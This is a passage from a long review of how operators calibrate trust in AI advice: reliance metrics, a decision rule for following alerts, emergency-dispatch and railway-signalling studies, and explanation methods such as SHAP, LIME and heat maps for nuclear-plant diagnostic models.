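| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Initial disagreements in which people switched | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Switched to correct advice | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kept a correct judgement against wrong advice | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Average trust was almost the same with the dashboard (4.20) and the chatbot (4.23), but people using the chatbot stuck to a correct judgement when given wrong advice in only 11 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for the dashboard. Someone looking only at the trust scores would have missed this difference. The accuracy figures are not very reassuring either, because a person who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 0.70.

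The two measures of appropriate reliance add up to 0.92, 0.79 and 0.59 for the three groups. Taken literally, these totals mean that people switched more readily to wrong advice than to right advice, and that the difference was largest with the chatbot. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included wrong verdicts that the model gave with high confidence. The figures are rough because each person saw only six wrong verdicts, fewer still counted towards the measure, and individual scores varied widely. The statistical tests show that the three groups differed overall, but do not separately confirm the gap between the dashboard and the chatbot.

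A single score for appropriate reliance can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two measures should therefore be reported separately.

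*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits the loss from poor reliance into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, the researchers calculate what an ideal decision-maker would score by accepting the AI's advice exactly as often as the real participants did, but always in the best cases.

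They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants accepted the advice somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from accepting it on the wrong questions, so merely lowering their trust would have barely improved their scores. The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate from limited data, and the main method probably overestimates it, but a more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

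### When it pays to follow an alert

An operator with perfectly calibrated trust still has to decide whether to act on an alert, and the right choice depends on the consequences as well as the probability that the alert is true. To derive the basic rule, let p be that probability. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true alert and C the harm from acting on a false one, both measured against the outcome of ignoring the alert.

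Acting then gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pB − (1 − p)C. Ignoring the alert counts as zero. Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, and rearranging gives the rule:

follow the alert if p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the operator should act on any alert that is more likely true than false. If a missed emergency is far worse than a false alarm, the threshold falls and the operator should act even on some alerts that are probably false.

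The starting value for p is the system's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true. This can be low for rare events. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 emergency calls, 100 are cardiac arrests. A model flags 80 of the arrests and wrongly flags 370 of the other 9,900 calls, fewer than 4 per cent. Of its 450 alerts, 80 are true, or 17.8 per cent. The model in the Copenhagen dispatch trial had the same positive predictive value.

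With p = 0.178, the rule becomes B > (0.822 / 0.178) × C, so following the alert is worthwhile if B is more than about 4.6 times C. For a suspected cardiac arrest, B is the improvement in the patient's chance of survival, and C includes the chance that someone else waits longer for the ambulance. B could easily be large enough in this case. The comparison depends heavily on how many ambulances are free, so the same alert may be worth following at four in the morning but not on a busy Saturday night.

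The 0.178 is an average over all alerts, and the operator often knows more about the current call. Suppose the dispatcher asks whether the patient is breathing normally and gets an answer that is three times as likely in a real arrest as in a false alarm. That triples the odds, raising p to about 0.39, and B then needs to be only about 1.5 times C. An answer that is three times as likely in a false alarm lowers p to about 0.07, and B would have to be nearly 14 times C. As with any check on a model's output, this adjustment is valid only if the model hasn't already used the answer.

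The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for one more reading, which is often the best choice when the delay does little harm. It also requires values for B and C. A dispatcher can't set these during a call, so the service would have to set them in advance and turn the result into an instruction.

Following the rule will sometimes look like over-reliance. If B is ten times C and p is 0.178, the operator should act on every alert, even though about 82 in 100 will be false. A case-by-case count would treat each response to a false alert as over-reliance, although the decision was sound given what the operator knew. Guo and colleagues avoid this by defining someone as over-reliant only if they choose the AI's answer over their own more often than the ideal decision-maker would. This is fairer to the operator, but it requires an estimate of what the operator could have known, which is much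 harder to obtain than a list of right and wrong answers.

### What a run of clean drills can show

The rule needs a value for p, but there are few real alerts for serious accidents from which to estimate it. Crews will mostly know a model from simulator drills. Suppose it has given the right advice in 20 drills out of 20. This is weak evidence that a crew can depend on the model, although the crew might reasonably feel that it can.

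If the model's true error rate is e, the probability of a clean run of 20 drills is (1 − e)^20. A model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would get through 20 drills without a mistake about 12 per cent of the time, so a clean run hardly rules out that error rate. Statisticians commonly calculate a 95 per cent upper bound, which here is the error rate at which a clean run would have a 5 per cent chance of happening. Solving (1 − e)^20 = 0.05 gives e = 0.139, so 20 clean drills are compatible with an error rate of up to 13.9 per cent.

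Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes far more drills. The smallest number of drills n for which 0.99^n is less than 0.05 is 299. A crew that ran one drill a week would need nearly six years without a single error by the model. One error would raise the requirement to 473 drills. For the failure rate of one in a million that Bye mentions for nuclear process control, the same calculation gives about three million drills without an error, which is one reason regulators cannot depend on this kind of testing alone.

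Sometimes 20 drills are still enough to make the decision. An error rate of 13.9 per cent means that the advice is right 86.1 per cent of the time, so the rule favours following it unless C is more than about six times B. C might be well under six times B for opening a spare cooling line, but over it for advice that could lead operators to isolate the wrong steam generator.

These figures assume that each drill is an independent draw from the mix of emergencies the plant will face, and that the model stays the same throughout. Running one pipe break 299 times with small variations doesn't meet the first condition, and if the vendor retrains the model halfway through, the count has to start again. If one real emergency in ten involves a failed sensor but none of the drills does, the model could pass all 299 drills, fail every time a sensor fails, and have a true error rate of 10 per cent.

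Every drill run also includes a fault, so drills can measure how often the model identifies the right fault, but not how often it raises an alert when nothing is wrong.

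## Can operators calibrate trust in a system they cannot inspect?

Researchers have to study live use to find out how operators deal with false alarms. Emergency dispatch suits this research because the same kinds of emergency recur every week, and researchers have run randomised trials there.

### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics who handle about 130,000 emergency calls a year. When a caller describes a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher has to recognise it, send an ambulance and a doctor, and talk the caller through chest compressions, all as quickly as possible. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether a machine-learning model could help.

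During calls, the model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from the conversation so far. When the probability passed a set threshold, the software randomly either displayed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or hid it and only recorded its time. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a doctor at once.

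Over 16 months the model flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 entered the trial. The researchers removed 4,588 of these, mostly because Denmark's cardiac arrest registry had no matching arrest, which meant the alert was false. They analysed the remaining 654 calls, all about real arrests.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests when they saw the alert (93.1 per cent) and 304 of 336 when they did not (90.5 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers started instructions for chest compressions in 64.8 per cent of calls with the alert and 61.9 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference either.

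The model by itself detected 85.0 per cent of the cardiac arrests in the 169,049 calls it processed, compared with 77.5 per cent for the dispatchers. However, only 17.8 per cent of its alerts were correct, whereas the dispatchers were right in 55.8 per cent of the calls in which they suspected an arrest.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and regret not training them more. On this reading, the dispatchers relied too little on the alerts. They missed 22 arrests despite a correct alert on the screen, and would have recognised the other 296 about 20 seconds sooner if they had acted on every alert immediately.

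But ignoring the alerts may have been sensible. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Most alerts would have changed nothing, because dispatchers recognised 600 of the 654 arrests anyway and had already sent a full response to about two-thirds of the false alerts. Of the alerts that would have changed a decision, only about 1 in 29 was right, compared with 17.8 per cent of all alerts. This figure is rough, because some of the 54 patients may already have had a full response on its way for another reason. By the rule for following an alert, obeying would be worthwhile only if the benefit were at least 28 times the harm. That may still be true of cardiac arrest, since the extra responses would have increased emergency dispatches by only 2.7 per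 cent.

The alerts may also have had little room to improve recognition. The trial included only calls that the model had flagged, and these were probably easier than average, because dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of them without help but only 77.5 per cent of all arrests. Even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of 9.5 percentage points, yet the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

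However, a lack of room for improvement can't explain why seeing the alert hardly sped dispatchers up. They recognised an arrest on average 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one. When they saw an alert, they may have spent those seconds asking whether the patient was breathing, which would be reasonable with so many false alarms, or they may have ignored it. The same dispatchers also worked in both groups, so if the alerts taught them what to listen for, they would have improved on calls where the alert was hidden too, and the trial would have underestimated the benefit.

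The trial cannot show that opacity was to blame, because no comparison group received alerts with explanations. The tool gave no explanation of its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, and *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* adds that the tool's details are proprietary. Explanations might have helped dispatchers pick out the true alerts, but a model with fewer false alarms might have helped just as much without them.

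### A Swedish trial with a different kind of advice

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) had a slightly better result in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. Dispatchers in Uppsala and Västmanland used the team's model when several low-priority patients were waiting for too few ambulances. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest estimated risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was lower. The dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses who had assessed the patients.

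The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, or if the patients tied. Across 1,245 such situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3 per cent of the time with the model and 62.5 per cent without it. The result needs to be confirmed in another trial, because the P value was .047, just under the usual .05 threshold, and the team stopped before reaching the 1,500 situations it had planned.

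If this result holds up, operators can benefit from advice even when they can hardly follow the reasons for it. The model combines 2,367 variables, more than half of them words and word pairs from the dispatchers' notes, although dispatchers could click for more information about an assessment. Its task was also easier than the Copenhagen model's. Dispatchers asked for the advice when they needed it, and following it did not require an extra ambulance, because the ambulance had to go to someone anyway. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared in the middle of a call, and accepting a false one could send out a crew unnecessarily.

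*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) covers 18 studies of AI in emergency dispatch published since 2021, only two of which were randomised trials. Lee and colleagues rated one trial at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other. Neither trial convinced them that AI consistently improves dispatch.

### Signallers who trust the system in normal running

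A study of British railway signallers looked more directly at whether trust varies with the situation. The signallers work with Automated Route Setting, which sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Programmers wrote its rules, so it is not a machine-learning system, but it does not show signallers which route it will set next. They have to predict that from experience. If they disagree with the route they expect, they can set a different one before the system acts or switch the automation off for part of the track.

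Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched 21 signallers at four control centres in 90-minute sessions and recorded every five seconds what each was doing. All had used the system for at least five years. In a questionnaire afterwards, they all agreed that it performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Their overall trust was neutral. Even so, only one chose to work without it.

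This looks like trust with good resolution in Lee and See's sense, because it depends on a condition that signallers can see for themselves. But Balfe and colleagues did not measure how well the system performs during disruption, so they can't confirm that the signallers were right. The problems during the sessions were also too small to show how signallers behave in a serious disruption.

Signallers spent between 1 and 19 per cent of their time intervening, and the amount varied considerably even between colleagues with almost identical traffic. The researchers compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they understood how the system works and why it makes its decisions. The groups differed on only one of the six questions about reliability and competence.

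The signallers who intervened least seem to have had more faith in the system than understanding of it, so it would be wrong to conclude that understanding had improved their calibration. They were also more likely to agree that the system gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it doesn't show its next route, and to feel certain that it would cope even when they had no reason to expect it to. Each comparison also involved only 13 or 14 people. With 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, about three significant differences would be likely to appear by chance, and the researchers found nine.

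### Underestimating a reliable adviser

Rejecting good advice is easier to study in the laboratory, where researchers control how often the advice is right. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three online experiments, each with 300 paid participants. In one, participants at a simulated chemical plant estimated the share of orange pixels in an image. The pixels represented reactive particles in a container, which was safe to store if the share was below 15 per cent. The other two experiments used simulated X-rays and loan applications.

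Each participant received ten recommendations. The researchers told some participants that the adviser was an AI, others that it was a conventional decision-support system, and the rest that it was an experienced colleague. Half of the participants received ten correct recommendations, while the other half received an obviously wrong one in seventh place. In the chemical plant, the adviser's error was to rate a container as 8 per cent reactive when 59 per cent of the pixels were orange.

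The advice was 90 or 100 per cent reliable, and the researchers had told all participants it was over 90 per cent reliable. On average, participants still estimated its reliability at only 84.7 per cent for loans, 77.0 per cent for X-rays and 74.6 per cent for the chemical plant. In the plant experiment, they rated their trust in the AI at 66.8 out of 100 and in the colleague at 78.8, even though both gave the same advice.

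These estimates are less unreasonable than they seem. Half of the participants had an adviser that was always right, so they could only misjudge its accuracy by underestimating it. Ten correct recommendations are also compatible with an error rate of up to 26 per cent, by the same calculation as for clean drills. And participants did not find out after each case whether the advice had been right, so if they misjudged the pixels themselves, correct advice would have looked wrong.

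### Following wrong advice

The same experiments also contain evidence of people trusting the system too much, but the researchers excluded those participants. Of the 150 people in each experiment who received the obviously wrong recommendation, 19 followed it exactly in the loan task, 32 in the X-ray task and 26 in the chemical plant. Rieger and colleagues removed them because they couldn't tell whether these people had trusted the system too much or hadn't paid enough attention. The exclusion was reasonable, but it may have removed the most trusting people and left a sample that was warier than the full group.

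Less obvious errors may mislead more people, as the results of the drone experiment suggest.

The first failure of a reliable system is especially dangerous, because the operator has had little reason until then to keep checking it. In the chemical-plant experiment, a single error lowered trust and estimates of reliability about equally for human and machine advisers. Balfe and colleagues cite earlier research in which the people most inclined to trust automation lost the most trust when it failed. But trust falls after the failure, when an emergency may already have gone wrong. Catching the first error matters more, and an operator can check an image that is mostly orange much more easily than a diagnosis based on 200 sensors.

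Pressure can lead people to rely on a system that they don't trust. Balfe and colleagues describe experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation when faults made the plant too difficult to run by hand. This isn't necessarily over-reliance, since a poor controller may still do better than an overwhelmed person. But these results mean we can't infer much about operators' trust from what they rely on in an emergency.

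The professional Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed a wrong classification, but an accident has no comparison group. The Copenhagen trial could have provided one. The software randomly displayed or hid more than 4,000 false alerts, so researchers could check whether seeing a false alert led dispatchers to send more ambulances. The published analysis instead combines the two groups' responses, which hides any over-reliance.

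### What might improve calibration without inspection

Operators can learn when to trust a system only if they find out whether it was right. Signallers often do find out, because they see which train the system let through and which ones it delayed. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 418 adults in the UK rated how far they trusted an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions, without learning the true diagnoses. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but they couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of how it changed over the 15 cases, so a small improvement remains possible.

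Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than the introduction the researchers gave them beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, and the introduction for about 3 per cent. But this difference is partly a result of using that gap to measure calibration, because the gap would vary with how well the AI had done on each set even if everyone gave the same trust rating. In the trust ratings themselves, the two accounted for similar shares of the variation, 6.4 per cent for the set of cases and 5.4 per cent for the introduction.

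Practice with the system's failures should help crews calibrate their trust if they learn to recognise the conditions in which it fails. Since a crew may see no failures in 20 ordinary drills, trainers need to include some deliberately. But a crew that sees the system fail in half of the drills may think it is right only half the time. Trainers can reduce this risk by stating the real error rate and linking each failure to a sign the crew can see.

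Showing people examples differs from giving them practice. Ventura and colleagues showed two high-confidence AI predictions to one group and two low-confidence predictions to another. The groups did not differ in trust or calibration.

Telling people how reliable a system is also seems to have a limited effect. Participants in the chemical-plant experiment had read that the advice was over 90 per cent reliable but still estimated its reliability at about 75 per cent. Ventura and colleagues cite other experiments in which the accuracy people observed often influenced them more than the accuracy they were told about.

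Describing specific limitations may work better. One group in the skin-lesion experiment learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's prediction considerably. The calibration of this group's ratings of individual cases differed from that of the least-informed group on only three of the six measures of the AI's performance. The groups' scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ after the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences.

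Displayed confidence is more promising in principle, because it can vary from case to case. The Swedish dispatchers saw a confidence colour, and the people judging skin lesions saw a score for how familiar each image was to the AI. But everyone who received advice also received these signals, so comparing them with the control group can't show whether the signals themselves helped.

A confidence display can also be badly wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2023) reports tests of four prediction models on data unlike their training examples. Each model gave a range that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time. For the data furthest from the training examples, three models' ranges contained it 12, 4 and 0 per cent of the time. The fourth model's ranges always contained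 it, but its predictions were poor too, so the ranges must have been very wide. The researchers recommend also showing users how far the current readings are from the training data.

### What people say they would do

Walker and colleagues also asked people at a 2023 nuclear instrumentation conference about relying on an algorithm they did not fully understand. They demonstrated an app that diagnoses faults in a plant's circulating water pumps and collected 32 responses. Eleven people said they would be comfortable making decisions with such an algorithm, 12 were neutral and nine said they would not. If the model contradicted their own conclusion, seven said they would trust the model, 16 were neutral and nine said they would not.

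The executive summary sounds more positive. It states that participants would probably be comfortable deciding without understanding the algorithm if the app gave them enough information to trust its recommendation. The basis for this claim is a correlation of 0.60 between the answers to two questions. But 27 of the 32 participants agreed that the app gave enough information, and only 11 were comfortable.

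The survey measured attitudes, not behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the respondents probably did not include the app's intended users, maintenance and diagnostics staff. One respondent said they would investigate the data the first time the model's output contradicted their own judgement, and would accept its output more readily afterwards if the model proved right. Many operators might do the same, but one correct output is very weak evidence that the next will be correct.

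Clinicians also say they trust AI less in more serious situations. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. They found that 75 per cent would trust an AI's recommendation for stable patients, compared with 44 per cent for critically ill patients. Unlike the signallers, the clinicians were not judging a system they had used for years, and only 22 had ever used AI in clinical practice. Their answers may therefore reflect the stakes more than knowledge of when an AI is likely to fail.

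### Which findings come from real operators

| Study | People | Situation | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues | Working dispatchers | Real emergencies | Recognition of cardiac arrest |
| Spangler and colleagues | Working dispatchers | Real calls with low priority | Choice of patient for the first ambulance |
| Balfe and colleagues | Working signallers | Real traffic, mostly running smoothly | Activity and stated trust |
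| Rieger and colleagues | Paid online participants | Simulated tasks | Agreement with advice, stated trust and estimated reliability |
| Ventura and colleagues | Members of the public | Images of skin lesions in an online study | Stated trust and estimated accuracy |
| Walker and colleagues | Conference attendees | Demonstration of an app | Attitudes |
| Darla and colleagues | Working clinicians | Hypothetical patients | Attitudes |

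Only the Copenhagen trial recorded what operators did in real emergencies, and none of these studies observed a plant crew in an accident. Balfe and colleagues warn that laboratory research on trust in automation has relied heavily on college students, who have little time to get to know a system. The online participants had only 10 or 15 cases to do this, whereas the signallers had at least five years.

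## Explanations computed after the output

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method computes after the model has finished. The model stays the same, so a plant can add explanations to a system it already has. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European EXPLAIN project, contrasts such explanations with simple models that people can read directly. It notes that Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft offer general-purpose explanation tools, while analytics products for industry, such as Trendminer and Seeq, often lack them.

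The common kinds of explanation give an operator quite different information:

| Kind | What it computes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each reading's share of the output | "Pressure +0.50, flow +0.30" |
| Heat map | Similar shares, drawn as colours on an image or diagram | Steam generator B in red |
| Counterfactual | A small change in the readings that would change the output | "Pipe break, if the water level were 4 cm lower" |
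| Similar past cases | The stored examples closest to the current one | Three simulator runs with their trends |
| Stated reasons | Text that a language model generates about its answer | "The rising level suggests a tube leak" |

### SHAP: dividing the output among the readings

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, one of the best-known methods of feature attribution, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) treats the model's inputs as the players. The payout is the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

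For a model with n readings, the share of reading i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of readings that leaves out i, |S| is the number of readings in it, and v(S) is the model's output when given only those readings. The sum covers every such S. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all possible orders of the readings in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the output when reading i is added to S.

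Suppose a model gives a 0.10 probability of a leak with no readings, 0.50 with pressure alone, 0.30 with flow alone and 0.90 with both. There are two possible orders:

- Pressure first: pressure raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, a gain of 0.40, and flow then adds another 0.40.
- Flow first: flow raises it from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20, and pressure then adds 0.60.

Pressure's share is the average of 0.40 and 0.60, which is 0.50. Flow's share is the average of 0.20 and 0.40, which is 0.30. These shares and the starting value of 0.10 add up to the model's output of 0.90.

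Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive division in which the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but the result may not answer an operator's question. An operator who distrusts the pressure reading might subtract its 0.50 from 0.90 and conclude that the model would have output 0.40 without it. The model would actually have output 0.30, because pressure and flow reinforce each other and SHAP splits their joint effect between them.

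If the pressure sensor is faulty and the real pressure is normal, the model still receives the same number as before, so neither its output nor the 0.50 attributed to pressure changes. The attribution shows what moved the output but cannot show whether the reading is correct. The operator can still use it to see that pressure is the first reading to compare with another gauge.

Attributions can also narrow down the kind of problem. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) gives an example from electricity grids, where an anomaly is more likely to have a cyber cause than a physical one if its score depends mainly on message timing and communication protocols. The report describes explanations as necessary but not sufficient for operational trust.

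*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes a method that looks for falsified reactor signals by using SHAP to explain a model's prediction error instead of a diagnosis. In the test data, falsified signals contributed negatively to the error, while the contributions of genuine signals were near zero. But the method cannot guarantee that an anomaly is a falsification, and the researchers also used separate rules to identify faulty sensors.

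### What it means to leave a reading out

Most models cannot run with blanks in place of missing readings. SHAP therefore fills the gaps with values from a set of background examples and averages the resulting outputs, so the share it gives each reading depends on which examples the developer chose. Suppose a leak score rises by 0.02 for every bar that the pressure falls, and the pressure is now 140 bar. If the background examples come from normal running, with an average of 155 bar, pressure receives 15 × 0.02 = 0.30. If they come from past disturbances, with an average of 142 bar, the same reading receives only 0.04. Both figures are correct, but an operator needs to know which comparison the display uses.

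The explanation also depends on whether the software fills in missing readings to fit the known ones. Suppose two gauges on the same pipe always agree, and the model uses only gauge A. Its output is 0.10 when neither reading is known and 0.90 when gauge A's reading is known. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP so that the filled-in values fit the known readings. Gauge B's reading then determines the value filled in for gauge A, so each gauge receives 0.40. A common shortcut treats the readings as independent, which gives gauge A 0.80 and gauge B nothing.

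In this example, only the shortcut shows which gauge the model uses. The original definition could lead an operator to believe that two instruments support the diagnosis, and to check the diagnosis against a gauge the model appears to have used already. But the shortcut has a serious drawback in a plant, where physics links most readings. It can combine a high flow with a closed valve, for example, and include the model's response to this impossible state in the average.

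Developers use such shortcuts because exact SHAP values take too long to compute. With 391 readings, the number of possible sets has 118 digits. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Faster versions exist for some types of model, such as decision trees.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

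Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain an output by building a small model that imitates the large one near the current case. Their method, LIME, makes many copies of the case with some inputs removed and runs the large model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the results, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

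The invented leak example has only four possible copies. Suppose the developer gives the actual case an influence of 1, each copy with one reading removed 0.5, and the copy with neither reading 0.25. The fitted weights are then 0.53 for pressure and 0.33 for flow, and the small model predicts 0.88 for the actual case instead of 0.90. If all four had equal influence, the weights would be 0.50 and 0.30, and the prediction would be 0.85. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, so its shares need not add up to the model's output.

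The input to a real model has too many possible altered copies to run them all, so LIME takes a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty, though Ribeiro and colleagues consider their method fairly robust to it. They also warn that if the model behaves very irregularly near the current case, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully. The software can estimate the mismatch and show it to the user, and it would be sensible to require this of any control-room display.

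Speed matters too. On a 2016 laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but around ten minutes for a large image model. Computers are much faster now, but LIME still has to run the model many times for each explanation.

The paper's most convincing use of LIME is to find a bad model before anyone relies on it. A classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94 per cent of held-back examples, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier would therefore probably fail on posts from elsewhere. An engineer could use LIME in the same way to check whether a plant model relies on quirks of the simulator.

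### A heat map on the plant diagram

Heat maps suit images best, because colours can mark the areas that influenced the output. Shin, Kang and colleagues, in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, turned plant readings into an image so they could use heat maps too. They arranged 391 readings from a simulated pressurised-water reactor by plant system on a grid of 38 by 50 cells. A neural network designed for images learned to recognise normal running and 15 faults. It was right 99.98 per cent of the time on new scenarios from the same simulator.

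Their explanations use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score for the diagnosed fault and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed, until the whole score has been divided among the original readings.

The researchers keep only positive contributions so that conflicting information does not confuse operators. This may remove the information an operator most needs. For example, if a model diagnoses a tube leak while the radiation monitor reads normal, that reading is evidence against the diagnosis, but a map of positive contributions would leave it out.

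A second step filters the map using a model of how mass and energy flow through the plant. The model lists the paths along which the effects of the diagnosed fault could spread. The software adds up the relevance scores along each path, displays the systems on the highest-scoring path and hides everything else.

For a simulated tube leak, the unfiltered explanation listed the steam generator, a feedwater heater and the essential service water system, which supplies cooling water to other equipment. The filter removed the service water system and added the pressuriser. Shin and colleagues count this as a success because operators would not understand the service water system as a cause.

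The filtered map is easier to understand but describes the model less accurately. If the network uses service-water readings to recognise a tube leak, it may have learned a quirk of the simulator, which the filter would hide. A filter that removed "Posting" from the religion classifier's explanation because it made no sense would also have hidden that classifier's fault. It may be reasonable to spare operators this detail during a disturbance, but engineers need the unfiltered map beforehand.

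The filter also evaluates only paths that follow from the diagnosed fault. If the diagnosis is wrong, the software will still select the best path for the wrong fault and display a physically plausible explanation. The researchers expect the display to foster trust, but they did not test it with operators and call for a usability evaluation.

### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the readings that would have led to a different output. The software usually searches for the smallest such change, or one that involves few readings. For example, it might report that the model would have diagnosed a pipe break if the water level in steam generator B had been 4 cm lower. If the level gauge can be wrong by 5 cm, the operator knows that the diagnosis depends on a difference too small to trust.

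Operators could easily misread this counterfactual as advice about the plant. It means that a lower water-level reading would have changed the diagnosis, but lowering the water would not repair a leak. The same output also usually has many counterfactuals, so the software has to select which to show. One might involve the water level and another the pressure. Unless the developer restricts the search, the software may also present a change that the plant could never undergo, such as a higher temperature in boiling water at the same pressure.

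Explanations by example show the stored cases most similar to the current one. An operator might see three simulator runs of a tube leak and compare their trends with the readings on the panel. Operators who already recognise faults by their patterns can do this quickly. If even the closest case looks quite different from the current one, the operator has a useful warning that the emergency may lie outside the training distribution.

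Software that explains an output by showing the closest case will always find one, however distant it is, so the display also needs to show the distance. Which case is closest depends on how similarity is calculated. Two cases may have nearly identical readings but very different representations inside the model. To explain the model's output, the software has to compare these internal representations, and an operator may find those comparisons harder to follow.

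### Two other nuclear systems

Cho and Lee note that AI diagnostic models have performed well, but that there has been little discussion of how their diagnoses should reach operators. *A reliable intelligent diagnostic assistant for nuclear power plants* (Park, Jo and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant designed to explain its diagnoses to operators, who may have to distinguish more than 200 abnormal scenarios. It uses SHAP to show the evidence for each diagnosis on an operator display. The abstract presents this as a solution to the unreliability of black-box AI, but SHAP does not make the diagnosis itself more reliable, and the abstract mentions no test with operators.

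Shin and Lee (2024), in *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI*, use explanations without asking the operator to interpret them. They assume that correct diagnoses of the same fault depend on similar readings each time, whereas misdiagnoses do not. A second model examines the relevance scores behind each diagnosis and flags diagnoses whose scores look wrong. The researchers trained this second model using the scores for the first model's second-choice diagnosis as examples of wrong scores.

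On simulated readings with more random noise than the training data, the diagnostic model was right 85.76 per cent of the time and made 5,755 errors. The second model flagged 5,068 of these errors (88.06 per cent) and 3.15 per cent of the correct diagnoses. These figures imply that about 82 per cent of flagged diagnoses were wrong. An operator could use such a flag in seconds, and the unflagged diagnoses would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for all diagnoses.

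It is less clear how well this would work in a real plant. The errors in the test came from random noise, which may scatter the relevance scores in a way that is easy to detect. A single stuck sensor might cause a wrong diagnosis with scores as orderly as those for a real fault. The test also included only the 15 faults that the model had learned. The researchers did not check whether the model's own confidence score would have caught the errors just as well.

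No operators took part in the test. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee write that a similar two-step process establishes trust in the model, but their abstract doesn't mention operators taking part either. These systems provide no evidence on whether explanations improve operators' decisions.

### Plausible explanations that misdescribe the model

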